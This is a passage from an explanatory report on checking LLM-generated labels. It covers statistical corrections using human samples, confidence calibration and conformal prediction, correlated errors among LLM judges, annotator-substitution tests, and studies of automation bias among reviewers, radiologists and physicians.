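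The basic correction can also make the estimate less precise. If only 5% of the texts were positive and the AI still wrongly flagged 40 of the 500 human-labeled texts and missed 10, the corrected estimate would have a margin of error of 2.7 points, compared with 1.9 for the human labels alone, because the AI's errors would vary more than the labels themselves.

A tuned version avoids this by giving the AI labels a weight, λ:

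estimate = λ × AI average over all texts + average of (human − λ × AI) in the sample

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic correction, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the AI is biased, and that a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. In the main example, the best λ is about 0.7, which reduces the margin from 2.7 to 2.4 points. In the example with rare positives, the best λ is about 0.25, and the margin is 1.8 points.

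### Regressions and unequal sampling

Prediction-powered inference extends the correction to medians and regression coefficients. For each, the team uses the human sample to estimate how far the AI's errors have shifted the result, then reverses that shift. In a regression, the correction multiplies each error by the values of the explanatory variables, so it depends on which texts the AI got wrong as well as how many.

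In the two-party example, a person could check 250 random posts from each party. If the sample reflected the true error rates, the correction would subtract six points from party A and add six to party B, and the false difference would disappear. The margin of error for the corrected difference would be about 5.4 points, compared with 7.5 for the 500 human labels alone.

The method does not depend on the AI being accurate, although a more accurate AI gives narrower intervals. Its standard form requires that the texts people checked come from the same population as the rest, and that nobody used the human labels to develop the AI. If a researcher used those 500 texts to improve the prompt, the correction will probably be too small.

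Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues propose, allows some texts to have a higher chance of selection than others. An expert labels the selected texts. A statistical model then learns to predict the expert's label from the LLM's label and other facts about the text. The researchers divide the texts into groups and make the predictions for each group with a model trained on the others, so no text influences its own prediction. Each text then receives a corrected value for use in the regression:

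corrected value = prediction + (expert label − prediction) / probability of selection

The second part applies only to texts that the expert labelled. Suppose the prediction is the AI's label and every text has a 5% chance of selection, as in the main example. A text that the AI wrongly flagged and the expert checked has a corrected value of 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.05, or −19. An unchecked text keeps the AI's label. The corrected values of all 10,000 texts add up to 3,000 + 20 × (10 − 40), or 2,400, which is again 24%. The value of −19 makes no sense as a label for one text because it also accounts for 19 similar errors that nobody found.

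Egami and colleagues require that the researcher know each text's probability of being selected for expert labelling and that no probability be zero. Random and stratified samples meet these conditions, but hand-picked items and samples of flagged items alone do not. The method also doesn't cover texts from a new population that was unavailable when the experts labelled their sample.

Confidence-driven inference chooses the sample more efficiently. The method, described in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024), uses the LLM's stated confidence to decide which texts people should label, then weights the results to allow for the unequal selection. If the stated confidence is misleading, people will spend time labelling less useful texts, but the estimate will not be biased. In tests on politeness, stance and bias in texts,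 it reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25% each time.

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt. Suppose the reviewers in the main example saw the AI's labels first and accepted half of its errors. They would record only 20 false flags and 5 misses, and the corrected estimate would be 27%, with a margin of 1.9 points. The interval would be narrower than before and would no longer include the true value of 24%.

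### What the corrections cost in practice

The researchers who studied LLM hacking also tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. One was to replace the LLM's label with the human one wherever a person had checked the text. This hardly helped, because most texts still had uncorrected LLM labels. Tests on the combined labels found differences in 30% to 38% of the cases where none existed.

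Confidence-driven inference reduced that rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it considerably. But the rate of missed or reversed differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than with the simple replacement. In the example of the two parties, a corrected analysis with a margin of 5.4 points would usually miss a real difference of three points. The uncorrected analysis, with a margin of 1.7 points, would often detect it, but would also show differences that don't exist.

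When people had labelled 1,000 texts, using only their labels reduced the overall risk to about 20% on average, lower than any method that used LLM labels. With very few human labels, adding labels from a strong LLM could reduce the risk. Choosing the model that performed best on the human sample, instead of always using GPT-4o, reduced the risk by about four points.

This result seems to conflict with the promise that a corrected estimate is at least as precise as the human labels alone. This may be partly because the mathematical guarantees mostly apply to large samples, while the researchers used between 25 and 1,000 human labels. With so few, a team can't accurately estimate the best weight for the AI labels. In several of the datasets, 1,000 texts were also a large part of the collection, so the LLM's labels could add less information.

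The corrections are therefore most likely to be worthwhile when the collection is much larger than the human sample and the AI's errors are fairly rare compared with the category under study. A team can calculate both estimates from the same human labels, but it should decide which one to report before it sees the results, so that it can't choose the one it prefers.

### Stopping when the answer is precise enough

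A team rarely knows in advance how many human labels it will need, and it may want to stop labeling as soon as the confidence interval is narrow enough. Stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an interval that remains valid whenever the team stops.

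One or more LLMs label each text as it arrives. A program uses earlier human labels to predict how uncertain the human label for the new text is. It then randomly decides whether a person should label the text too, with a higher probability for more uncertain texts and a set minimum for every text. At the start, when there are too few human labels to learn from, every text has the same probability.

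To calculate the interval, the program makes a series of imaginary bets against each possible value of the true share. Each series starts with a stake of 1, and the program sets each bet before it reads the next label. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The 95% interval contains every value whose stake has not reached 20. Because the 5% limit covers the whole series, the team can check the interval after every label and stop at any point.

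Gao and colleagues tried this method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, and estimated that an LLM made the same choice as a person about 62% of the time. They needed about 870 human labels on average to get an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method that also allows early stopping. The saving in labels was about 15% for the political leaning of news articles and 17% for the share of headlines containing misinformation.

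However, a team that wants to be able to stop at any time needs more human labels to get an equally precise estimate. A team that fixed its sample size in advance would need only about 360 random human labels, and no LLM, for an interval 10 points wide around 62%. In the researchers' simulation, with a budget of about 2,000 human labels, the interval was 5.4 points wide if the team could stop at any time and 3.4 points if it calculated the interval only once, at the end. Adaptive auditing therefore suits a continuous stream of texts, or a job in which the team can't plan the sample size. For a fixed collection, an ordinary random sample may require less work.

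In the simulation, checking texts on which the LLMs disagreed worked markedly worse than the learned rule, and checking those on which they were undecided on average worked about as well as choosing texts uniformly at random. The method also assumes that human labels contain no errors and that the texts keep coming from the same population. If a complaints office starts receiving complaints about a new product halfway through, the guarantee no longer holds.

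### The individual labels remain wrong

These methods correct totals, averages and regression estimates, but they don't correct the label on any one person's file unless someone has read that file. Egami and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining patterns in a collection from classifying each text in it.

Suppose the 10,000 texts in the main example are benefit claims, and "positive" means that the AI suspects fraud. The agency can correctly report that about 24% of claims are suspect, not 30%. But if the AI wrongly flagged 40 of the 500 claims in the sample, it probably wrongly flagged about 800 of the 10,000, and the check has cleared only the 40 people in the sample. About 760 others may still lose their benefits or face an investigation, and the corrected total doesn't show who they are.

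Camuffo and colleagues advise against using LLM labels to decide high-stakes individual cases, such as hiring, performance evaluation or clinical diagnosis. They would allow the labels only as advice, under strict human oversight. In the benefits example, people would have to read the roughly 2,850 remaining flagged claims to find the 760 that the AI wrongly flagged.

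## Can a second AI or a confidence score replace the human check?

An agency that doesn't want people to read all 2,850 flagged claims has two common alternatives. It can accept the AI's high-confidence labels and send only the rest to people, or it can have a second AI check the first one's labels. Either can save a lot of reading, but the agency still needs human labels to find out how many errors remain.

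### Accepting high-confidence labels

An LLM's confidence in a label may be a number the model outputs when prompted, the probability it assigned to the label, or the share of repeated runs that produced the label. Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the labels are right, so that, for example, about 90% of labels with 90% confidence are correct.

Suppose the AI in the document example gives a confidence score for each of its 100,000 labels. The team accepts the labels above a threshold, and people read the other 10,000 documents. The AI makes 1,600 errors overall, and the calibration of its scores determines how many of them people have a chance to catch.

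| Group | Labels | Average confidence | Errors if calibrated | Errors if miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 90,000 | 99.8% | 180 | 900 |
| Sent to people | 10,000 | 85.8% | 1,420 | 700 |
| Total | 100,000 | 98.4% | 1,600 | 1,600 |

In both cases the average confidence equals the AI's overall accuracy, 98.4%, so comparing those two figures would not reveal the miscalibration. But the miscalibrated AI passes 900 errors, five times as many as the calibrated one. If 500 of those errors are missed relevant documents, recall can't exceed 86%, even if people correct every error they see. With calibrated confidence and the same corrections, recall would be at least 95%.

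The people reading the 10,000 documents would not notice. They would overturn 7% of the labels instead of the expected 14%, which might look like good news. A random sample of 1,000 accepted labels would give a better warning, because it would contain about ten errors instead of two.

To be useful, a confidence score has to be not only calibrated but also lower for wrong labels than for right ones. A program that calls every document irrelevant with 96.4% confidence is perfectly calibrated, since 96.4% of the documents are irrelevant. But with a threshold of 95%, the team would accept all its labels and lose every relevant document.

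LLMs' confidence seems least dependable on difficult items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites 2025 research that found LLMs poorly calibrated when judging items on which people disagree. Low confidence can still point to errors, as it did in the study of software records, but it doesn't show how many high-confidence labels are wrong.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

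Conformal prediction uses human labels to set the threshold, and it works even if the confidence scores are miscalibrated. Suppose people label a random sample of 500 documents and the team wants a 95% guarantee. The team looks up the AI's confidence in the correct label of each document and finds the highest level that at least 476 of the 500 reach (501 × 0.95, rounded up), say 20%.

For each new document, the team keeps every label the AI gives at least 20% confidence. If the AI gives 30% to "relevant" and 70% to "not relevant", the team keeps both labels and a person decides. If it gives only 5% to "relevant", the team accepts "not relevant" without a human check. On average, the labels kept will include the correct one for at least 95% of new documents, as long as these come from the same population as the sample.

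This doesn't guarantee that 95% of the accepted labels are correct. If half the documents keep both labels, each of those documents includes the correct one, so all the errors fall in the other half, where up to 10% of the labels could be wrong. The method doesn't guarantee 95% recall either. In the example, a system that kept only "not relevant" for every document would include the correct label 96.4% of the time but find no relevant documents.

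A team can get a guarantee about recall by setting the threshold using only relevant documents. To guarantee 95% recall, it needs at least 19 relevant documents, which means reading about 530 random documents if prevalence is 3.6%. But the guarantee holds only on average across the samples the team might have drawn. With 19 relevant documents, about one sample in 20 would set a threshold that gives recall below 85%. The recall figure also assumes that people correctly judge every document sent to them.

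The method therefore reduces the number of documents people read, but it starts from human labels, and any errors in those labels carry over. It also needs new labels when the documents change.

### When two AIs make the same mistakes

A second AI is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the relevant documents, and their errors are independent, they both miss p₁ × p₂. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

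joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The AI in the example misses 600 of the 3,600 relevant documents, or one in six. Suppose a second AI also misses one in six, and the team keeps every relevant document that either one finds.

| Correlation between errors | Relevant documents both miss | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 97% |
| 0.21 | 205 | 94% |
| 0.39 | 295 | 92% |
| 0.56 | 380 | 89% |
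| 1 | 600 | 83% |

The three middle values come from experiments with LLM judges, which evaluate or label material in place of people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured 0.21 among five small open models, each used with two prompts. They measured an average of 0.56 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were asked to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Kohli found 0.39 among nine models that classified how one sentence relates to another. Correlations in document review may differ, but a team shouldn't assume they are zero.

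The three leading models were 91% to 93% accurate, yet they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, a label they agree on is wrong about 5% of the time, compared with less than 1% if their errors were independent. Agreement is some evidence that a label is correct, but much weaker evidence than one would expect from the models' separate accuracy figures.

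Using models from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In the New York annotation experiment, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 agreed with each other more (an F1 of 0.62) than with people (0.47 and 0.44).

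Shared errors also distort a validation in which the second AI supplies the reference labels. Suppose the second AI marks 3,000 of the relevant documents and nothing else. If its errors are independent of the first AI's, the first AI finds 2,500 of them, and its measured recall is 83%, which is its true recall. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, the first AI finds 2,780, and its measured recall is 93%. Kim and colleagues observed this kind of inflation on the multiple-choice questions, where judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. The judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

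A second AI may not help job applicants much. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen LLM to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been 0.3%.

### Voting among several models

A larger panel of models has the same problem. Researchers often describe a panel by its effective number of independent votes:

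effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli's nine models came from seven model families, but their average correlation was 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models can't raise this number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation, or about 2.6. Hossain and colleagues found that their ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes, and they warn that this figure measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how accurate the majority will be.

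Kohli tested the nine models on three sets of 1,000 items, using the majority label of 100 people as the reference. The models' majority vote was barely better than the best single model on one set and worse on the other two.

| Set | Majority of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

If the models' errors on MNLI had been independent, their majority vote would have been correct about 94% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate models did little to bring the actual accuracy closer to that figure.

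Some teams use a unanimous vote among models as a measure of confidence. On MNLI, all nine models agreed on 319 items, and 90.9% of those labels were right. A team that accepted those labels and sent the other 681 items to people would have accepted 29 wrong labels. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so the error rate would probably be lower in an ordinary collection. Some of the 29 may also have had more than one reasonable answer.

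Mixing strong and weak models gives more independent votes, but not necessarily better decisions. Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones and raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

Researchers can also overstate their evidence by counting every vote separately. Ten models that each judge the same 100 items produce 1,000 votes, but the sample is still 100 items. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, treating the votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each item once.

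A second model can still be worth its cost. In the document example, it would find 220 of the 600 missed documents even with a correlation of 0.56. People could read the documents the two models disagree on, as long as they also check a random sample of the documents the models agree on.

### When an LLM may stand in for a human annotator

Human labels also contain errors, so it may be unreasonable to demand perfection from an LLM. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* instead compares the LLM with individual annotators. At least three people label a random sample, usually of 50 to 100 items. For each person in turn, the researcher measures whether that person or the LLM agrees better with the others.

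Because an LLM is cheaper than human annotators, the test allows it to do slightly worse than they do. The recommended allowance is 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts. The LLM counts as beating an annotator if its score is significantly higher than that person's score minus the allowance, and it passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators.

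On nine of the ten datasets tested, at least one LLM passed with some choice of prompt. But results varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, LLMs passed for features involving colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. An organisation therefore has to run the test separately for each kind of label.

The basic test is poorly suited to rare categories. Suppose three lawyers agree on all 100 documents in a sample, four of which are relevant. A program that marks every document irrelevant does worse than each lawyer on only four documents, well within the 10-point allowance, so it would pass. The researchers propose a modified version for such unbalanced data.

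*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that doesn't require the same people to label every item. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each and replaces one with the LLM's. The LLM passes only if the results show, at the 5% significance level, that the substitution lowers agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) by less than a set margin, which by default is 10% of the disagreement among the people. An LLM can therefore fail even when measured agreement doesn't drop, if the result is too uncertain. In the lawyers' example, alpha would fall from 1 to about 0.49, so the program would fail.

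Omar and colleagues tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, the LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. They passed in 95 when each combination used the best of up to five prompting methods, though trying several methods and reporting the best also gives an unsuitable LLM more chances to pass. All the text models passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasiveness or hate speech.

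The researchers could check the test against known correct answers on one set of photographs. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. About 100 items were often enough. But Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because even random labels can then pass.

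Passing a test based on a group of annotators' labels shows that an LLM is about as good as a typical member of that group. An LLM that matched the human reviewers in the opioid study might pass such a test and still miss more than a third of the relevant documents. It would also get credit for any mistakes it shared with them. The test doesn't measure whether the LLM shares errors with another AI, which matters if the organisation wants to use one to check the other.

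### Validating labels without human ones

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a preliminary staff paper from the US Federal Reserve, proposes a method that requires no human labels. An LLM labels a passage, for example as "negative". It is then prompted to write many new passages that fit the label and share the original's general topic, style and length. Another program measures how similar in meaning the new passages are to the original and to each other. If they are much less similar to the original than to each other, the method rejects the label.

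The method has two preconditions. When the LLM labels the passages it has written, it must nearly always give each one the label it was written for. Passages written for different labels must also be clearly distinguishable. These conditions rule out, for example, an LLM that writes positive passages whatever label it receives.

Hansen tried the method on sentences from financial news that people had already labelled. It accepted 82% of the LLM's labels on sentences where people agreed and 68% where they agreed less. It also accepted some positive and negative labels on sentences that people had called neutral. Hansen argues that many of these sentences could affect share prices, so the LLM's labels may reflect something the people missed. That is plausible, but the method can't show whether it is true. Hansen leaves the researcher to decide whether human labels or the LLM's consistency defines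 the truth.

Hansen acknowledges that the method would miss errors in which the LLM confuses two labels when reading and makes the opposite confusion when writing, though she considers this highly unlikely. A simpler failure may be more common in document review. Suppose an email about a secret deal uses an innocent-looking code name. The LLM labels it "not relevant" and writes ordinary office emails to match. These resemble the original, so the method could accept the wrong label, which a lawyer who knew the code name would reject immediately.

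The method may still help find doubtful labels when human labels are scarce. For instance, it rejected a mistaken claim that a bank's filing discussed investments. But it also rejects some sensible labels, and it can't test a label such as "hate speech" if the LLM refuses to write examples. Someone would have to read a random sample of the accepted labels to know how many are wrong.

### Admitting only judges that agree with people

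Another approach lets AI judges work alone only after they have matched human labels well enough. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Singapore's government technology agency developed with university researchers to test applications such as chatbots for staff. People label some of the chatbot's answers, and up to three LLM judges score the same answers. A judge can vote on the remaining answers only if its macro F1 (the average of its F1 scores for each category) is above 0.5. If no judge qualifies, the system withholds the automated score.

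Testing each criterion separately makes sense because the judges' performance varied widely. In the experiments, the best judge's agreement with people (kappa) was 0.82 for bias but only 0.17 for coherence.

However, 0.5 is a low threshold. Random labels score about 0.5 when two categories are equally common. In the document example, the program that discards everything would narrowly fail with 0.49, but a judge that found only 2% of the relevant documents and marked no others as relevant would pass with 0.51. Tan and colleagues describe the threshold as a local quality check, not proof that a judge is correct, and encourage teams to choose a threshold that suits their application.

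There can also be too few human labels to support the decision. By default, people review 20% of the answers. In a three-week pilot with four applications, they reviewed about 40 answers, or roughly ten per application. If a judge agrees with people on eight answers out of ten, its true agreement rate could be between about 49% and 94%.

Reviewers also see an AI judge's suggested label before choosing their own. They have to select a label rather than just approve the suggestion. Tan and colleagues intend this to guard against automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it adequately, but the pilot didn't test whether it works. Annotators in the New York experiment also had to select their labels, yet showing them GPT-4's suggestions greatly raised GPT-4's measured F1. A similar effect here could lift a judge from below the threshold to well above it. Teams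 can avoid this by hiding the suggestions on the answers they use to test the judges.

Tan and colleagues also warn that teams who evaluate an application after every small change may find repeated human review impractical, and may then rely on the AI judges alone without comparing them with human labels. The researchers consider this useful as a stopgap but substantially riskier.

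## Why do reviewers accept wrong AI labels?

Human reviewers accept some wrong AI labels even when they have time, instructions and a reason to care. Psychologists have identified several causes, but they first studied most of them in cockpits, laboratories and hospitals. It is less certain how much each one matters for labelling documents.

### Following the AI and missing what it missed

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a reviewer follows wrong advice, for example by leaving an irrelevant document marked relevant. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks something, such as a relevant document in the discard set, because the system didn't flag it.

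In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid often missed events that it did not flag, and they did worse at monitoring than students without it. They also followed its wrong instructions when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

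The evidence from labelling is less complete. In the New York experiment, annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions chose about twice as many of its labels as those who didn't, but nobody established which labels were wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2010 study by Fort and Sagot in which people corrected a program's grammatical labels, such as "noun" or "verb". The errors that remained were more systematic than those of people who labelled from scratch, and so more likely to distort a comparison.

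A first answer can also influence a judgment, whatever its source. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) called this anchoring. They spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25 for people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 for those who saw it stop at 65. According to Beck and colleagues, Rastogi and others later found that people anchor more on an AI's advice when they have little time to decide.

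Anchoring may explain part of the New York result, since telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. But annotators who weren't told may have guessed. A reviewer also can't adjust a yes-or-no label part of the way, as people do with a number, so anchoring would have to work by drawing the reviewer's attention to evidence for the suggested answer.

### When correcting takes more work than approving

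Beck and colleagues tested several possible causes in a labelling task with 2,784 crowd workers in the United States. Each participant checked ten tables from company reports. A sentence above each table gave the company's greenhouse gas emissions for one year and category, "according to the AI", and the participant marked this value correct or incorrect. The researchers had in fact chosen the values by hand and had modelled the wrong ones on mistakes LLMs had made in earlier work. Experts had already established the right answers.

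Everyone saw the same three tables first, then seven more in random order, four with a wrong value and three with a right one. The researchers randomly varied three features of the task and measured performance on those seven tables.

| Feature | Versions | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed to reject a value | Mark it incorrect, or also enter the right value | Fewer rejections when participants had to enter a value |
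| First three values | All right, or all wrong | No meaningful effect |
| Bonus | None, or £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | No meaningful effect |

Extra work is well known to affect survey answers. People who learn that a certain answer brings follow-up questions give it less often. In this study, participants who had to enter the right value accepted more of the wrong values, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. When the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, accuracy did not differ between the groups.

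Accuracy depends on both how many wrong values people accept and how many right ones they reject, so it can rise even when they accept more errors. If participants accepted 4 points more of the wrong values and rejected 10 points fewer of the right ones, accuracy over the seven tables would rise by 2 points. Beck and colleagues stress the accepted errors in their abstract and attribute them to a mental shortcut. That is plausible, but having to find the right value may also have made some participants look again and realise that the AI's value was right.

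In document review, the wrong labels that reviewers accept may matter more than overall accuracy. If a firm required a written reason for every change to a label in the discard set, reviewers would probably make fewer unnecessary changes, but they would also leave more relevant documents there. Where a miss is ten times as harmful as a false positive, the requirement could make the review worse overall.

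### Attitudes to AI and knowledge of the rules

A week before the task, the researchers surveyed 3,187 people about their attitudes to AI and automation, and 1,230 of them went on to check the tables. The more sceptical half were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong values, although they also rejected more correct ones. This pattern remained after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

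Beck and colleagues call attitudes to AI the strongest predictor of performance. But they couldn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptical people may have done better for some other reason, such as being more careful. More than half of the participants hadn't taken the attitude survey, and they performed much like those who favoured AI. An organisation that recruits reviewers without asking about their attitudes may therefore get people inclined to accept the AI's labels.

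The type of error mattered far more than anything the researchers varied. Participants caught 82% of values with a simple slip, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of values that broke the rules for what counted as a company's emissions. On another table, where the value was right for a technical reason, only 21% recognised this.

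Participants spent about as long on wrong values (54 seconds on average) as on right ones (55 seconds). The bonus didn't help, though it was small. Many participants probably accepted wrong values because they didn't understand the rules well enough to recognise the errors. A contract lawyer who doesn't know a project's code name has the same problem, and more careful reading may not solve it.

The experiment had no group that worked without the AI's values. It can't show how many of the mistakes people would have made anyway.

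### Rare errors, tiredness and growing trust

Most reviewers see far fewer errors than these participants, who saw a wrong value in more than half of the last seven tables. People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), people looked for tools among pictures of other objects, much as a security officer looks for weapons in luggage. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop looking sooner and become more willing to answer "no".

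The experiment used pictures, so applying its result to documents is an inference. If the result also applies to documents, it affects the samples teams use to estimate recall. In the earlier example, a person read 4,800 discarded documents, 30 of them relevant. A reviewer who missed 7% of the relevant ones would find about 28 and estimate recall at 84%, close to the true 83%. One who missed 30% would find 21 and estimate recall at 88%.

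Tiredness has a similar effect. Mackworth (1948) asked people to watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report when its hand occasionally made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the emissions task was too short to test this for labelling. Their participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one, but they may have become quicker with practice.

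A long run of correct outputs can also make people less watchful. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do several flight tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. People noticed fewer of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. Three correct values at the start of the emissions task had no such effect, but three may be too few to produce one.

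Years of experience with a tool may have a larger effect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large American health system that introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The tool moves suspicious scans to the top of the queue and highlights the suspected clot. Radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate stabilised.

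This could mean that the radiologists had learned to tell when the AI was right, or that they had stopped checking it properly. Suppose the AI flags clots on 1,000 scans each year, 100 of them wrongly. In the first year, radiologists reject 300 flags, including 90 of the wrong ones. If they then learn to recognise real clots, they might reject 120 flags the next year, still including 90 wrong ones. If they only become more willing to agree with the AI, the 120 might include 36 wrong ones. The rejection rate is 12% either way, but 10 patients are wrongly diagnosed in the first case and 64 in the second.

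Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after the tool arrived, which is somewhat reassuring, but death rates are a crude measure of diagnostic errors.

### Wrong advice given to trained physicians

People trained in AI can still accept its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o.

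Half of the physicians could see GPT-4o's unmodified recommendations. The other half could see recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to then scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unmodified recommendations | Errors in three of six cases |
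|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in the main score was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7), averaged over all six cases. Only three of the cases contained errors, so if the errors did not affect scores on the other three, the difference on the cases with errors would be about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still.

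The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed recommendations were worse than none. Every group was trained, and the course may have prevented some mistakes. An AI that is wrong in half of all cases would also be unusually bad. Physicians might become suspicious of it, or they might trust a more accurate AI even more and miss its rare errors.

The trial also can't show whether the physicians did worse because the wrong advice came from an AI or just because it was wrong. They might have made the same mistakes if the advice had come from a colleague or a textbook. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias, but wrong advice from any source could widen that gap.

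To separate the two, researchers could give physicians identical advice and vary only its stated source. One group would receive correct advice from an "AI", another wrong advice from an "AI", and two more groups would receive the same texts from a "colleague". The effect specific to automation is then:

automation effect = (correct AI − wrong AI) − (correct colleague − wrong colleague)

Each term is a group's average score. If wrong advice lowered scores by 12 points when it came from an AI and by 8 when it came from a colleague, automation would account for 4 of the 12 points. A fifth group without advice would show whether physicians do better on their own. Comparing two differences as precisely as one takes about four times as many people, so the trial would need roughly 176 physicians instead of 44, before adding the fifth group.

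Changing only the stated source might miss part of the effect. If people believe LLMs because they write fluently and at length, the same words attributed to a colleague would be equally persuasive, so researchers would also have to vary the style.

The cause of these mistakes is less certain than the risk. Whatever the cause, an organisation that shows reviewers wrong labels should expect them to accept some. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy, for instance whether it would help to remind people that a suggestion came from an AI. A trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, has since tested one possible remedy.

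### The radiologists who disagreed in 2% of cases

People do not always follow an AI. A study at Northwell Health, a hospital network in New York, covered 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism that radiologists and an AI tool from Aidoc had both assessed. The radiologists overrode the AI in about 2% of cases, and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* presents this result as strong evidence for human judgment.

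*AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that radiologists and the AI agreed on 97.8% of the scans. Specialists reviewed all the disagreements and sided with the radiologists in 88.7% of them. The published rates imply that about 160 of the roughly 700 disagreements were AI findings that radiologists rejected. In the other 540 or so, the radiologist reported a clot that the AI hadn't flagged.

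Most of the "overrides" were therefore clots that radiologists found without the AI's help, not warnings they rejected. The specialists confirmed about 90% of these clots. This is evidence against the idea that experts stop looking once a system has found nothing. Without the radiologists, the hospitals would have missed about 15% of the confirmed clots.

The study provides much less information about how often radiologists accepted the AI's mistakes, because the specialists reviewed only disagreements, and a wrong label that a radiologist accepts counts as an agreement. One of the researchers said that radiologists working with the AI detected 99.2% of clots. The figures suggest that this percentage treats a clot as missed only if the AI flagged it and a radiologist wrongly rejected it, which happened with about 24 of nearly 3,000 clots. If so, it leaves out any clot that both missed.

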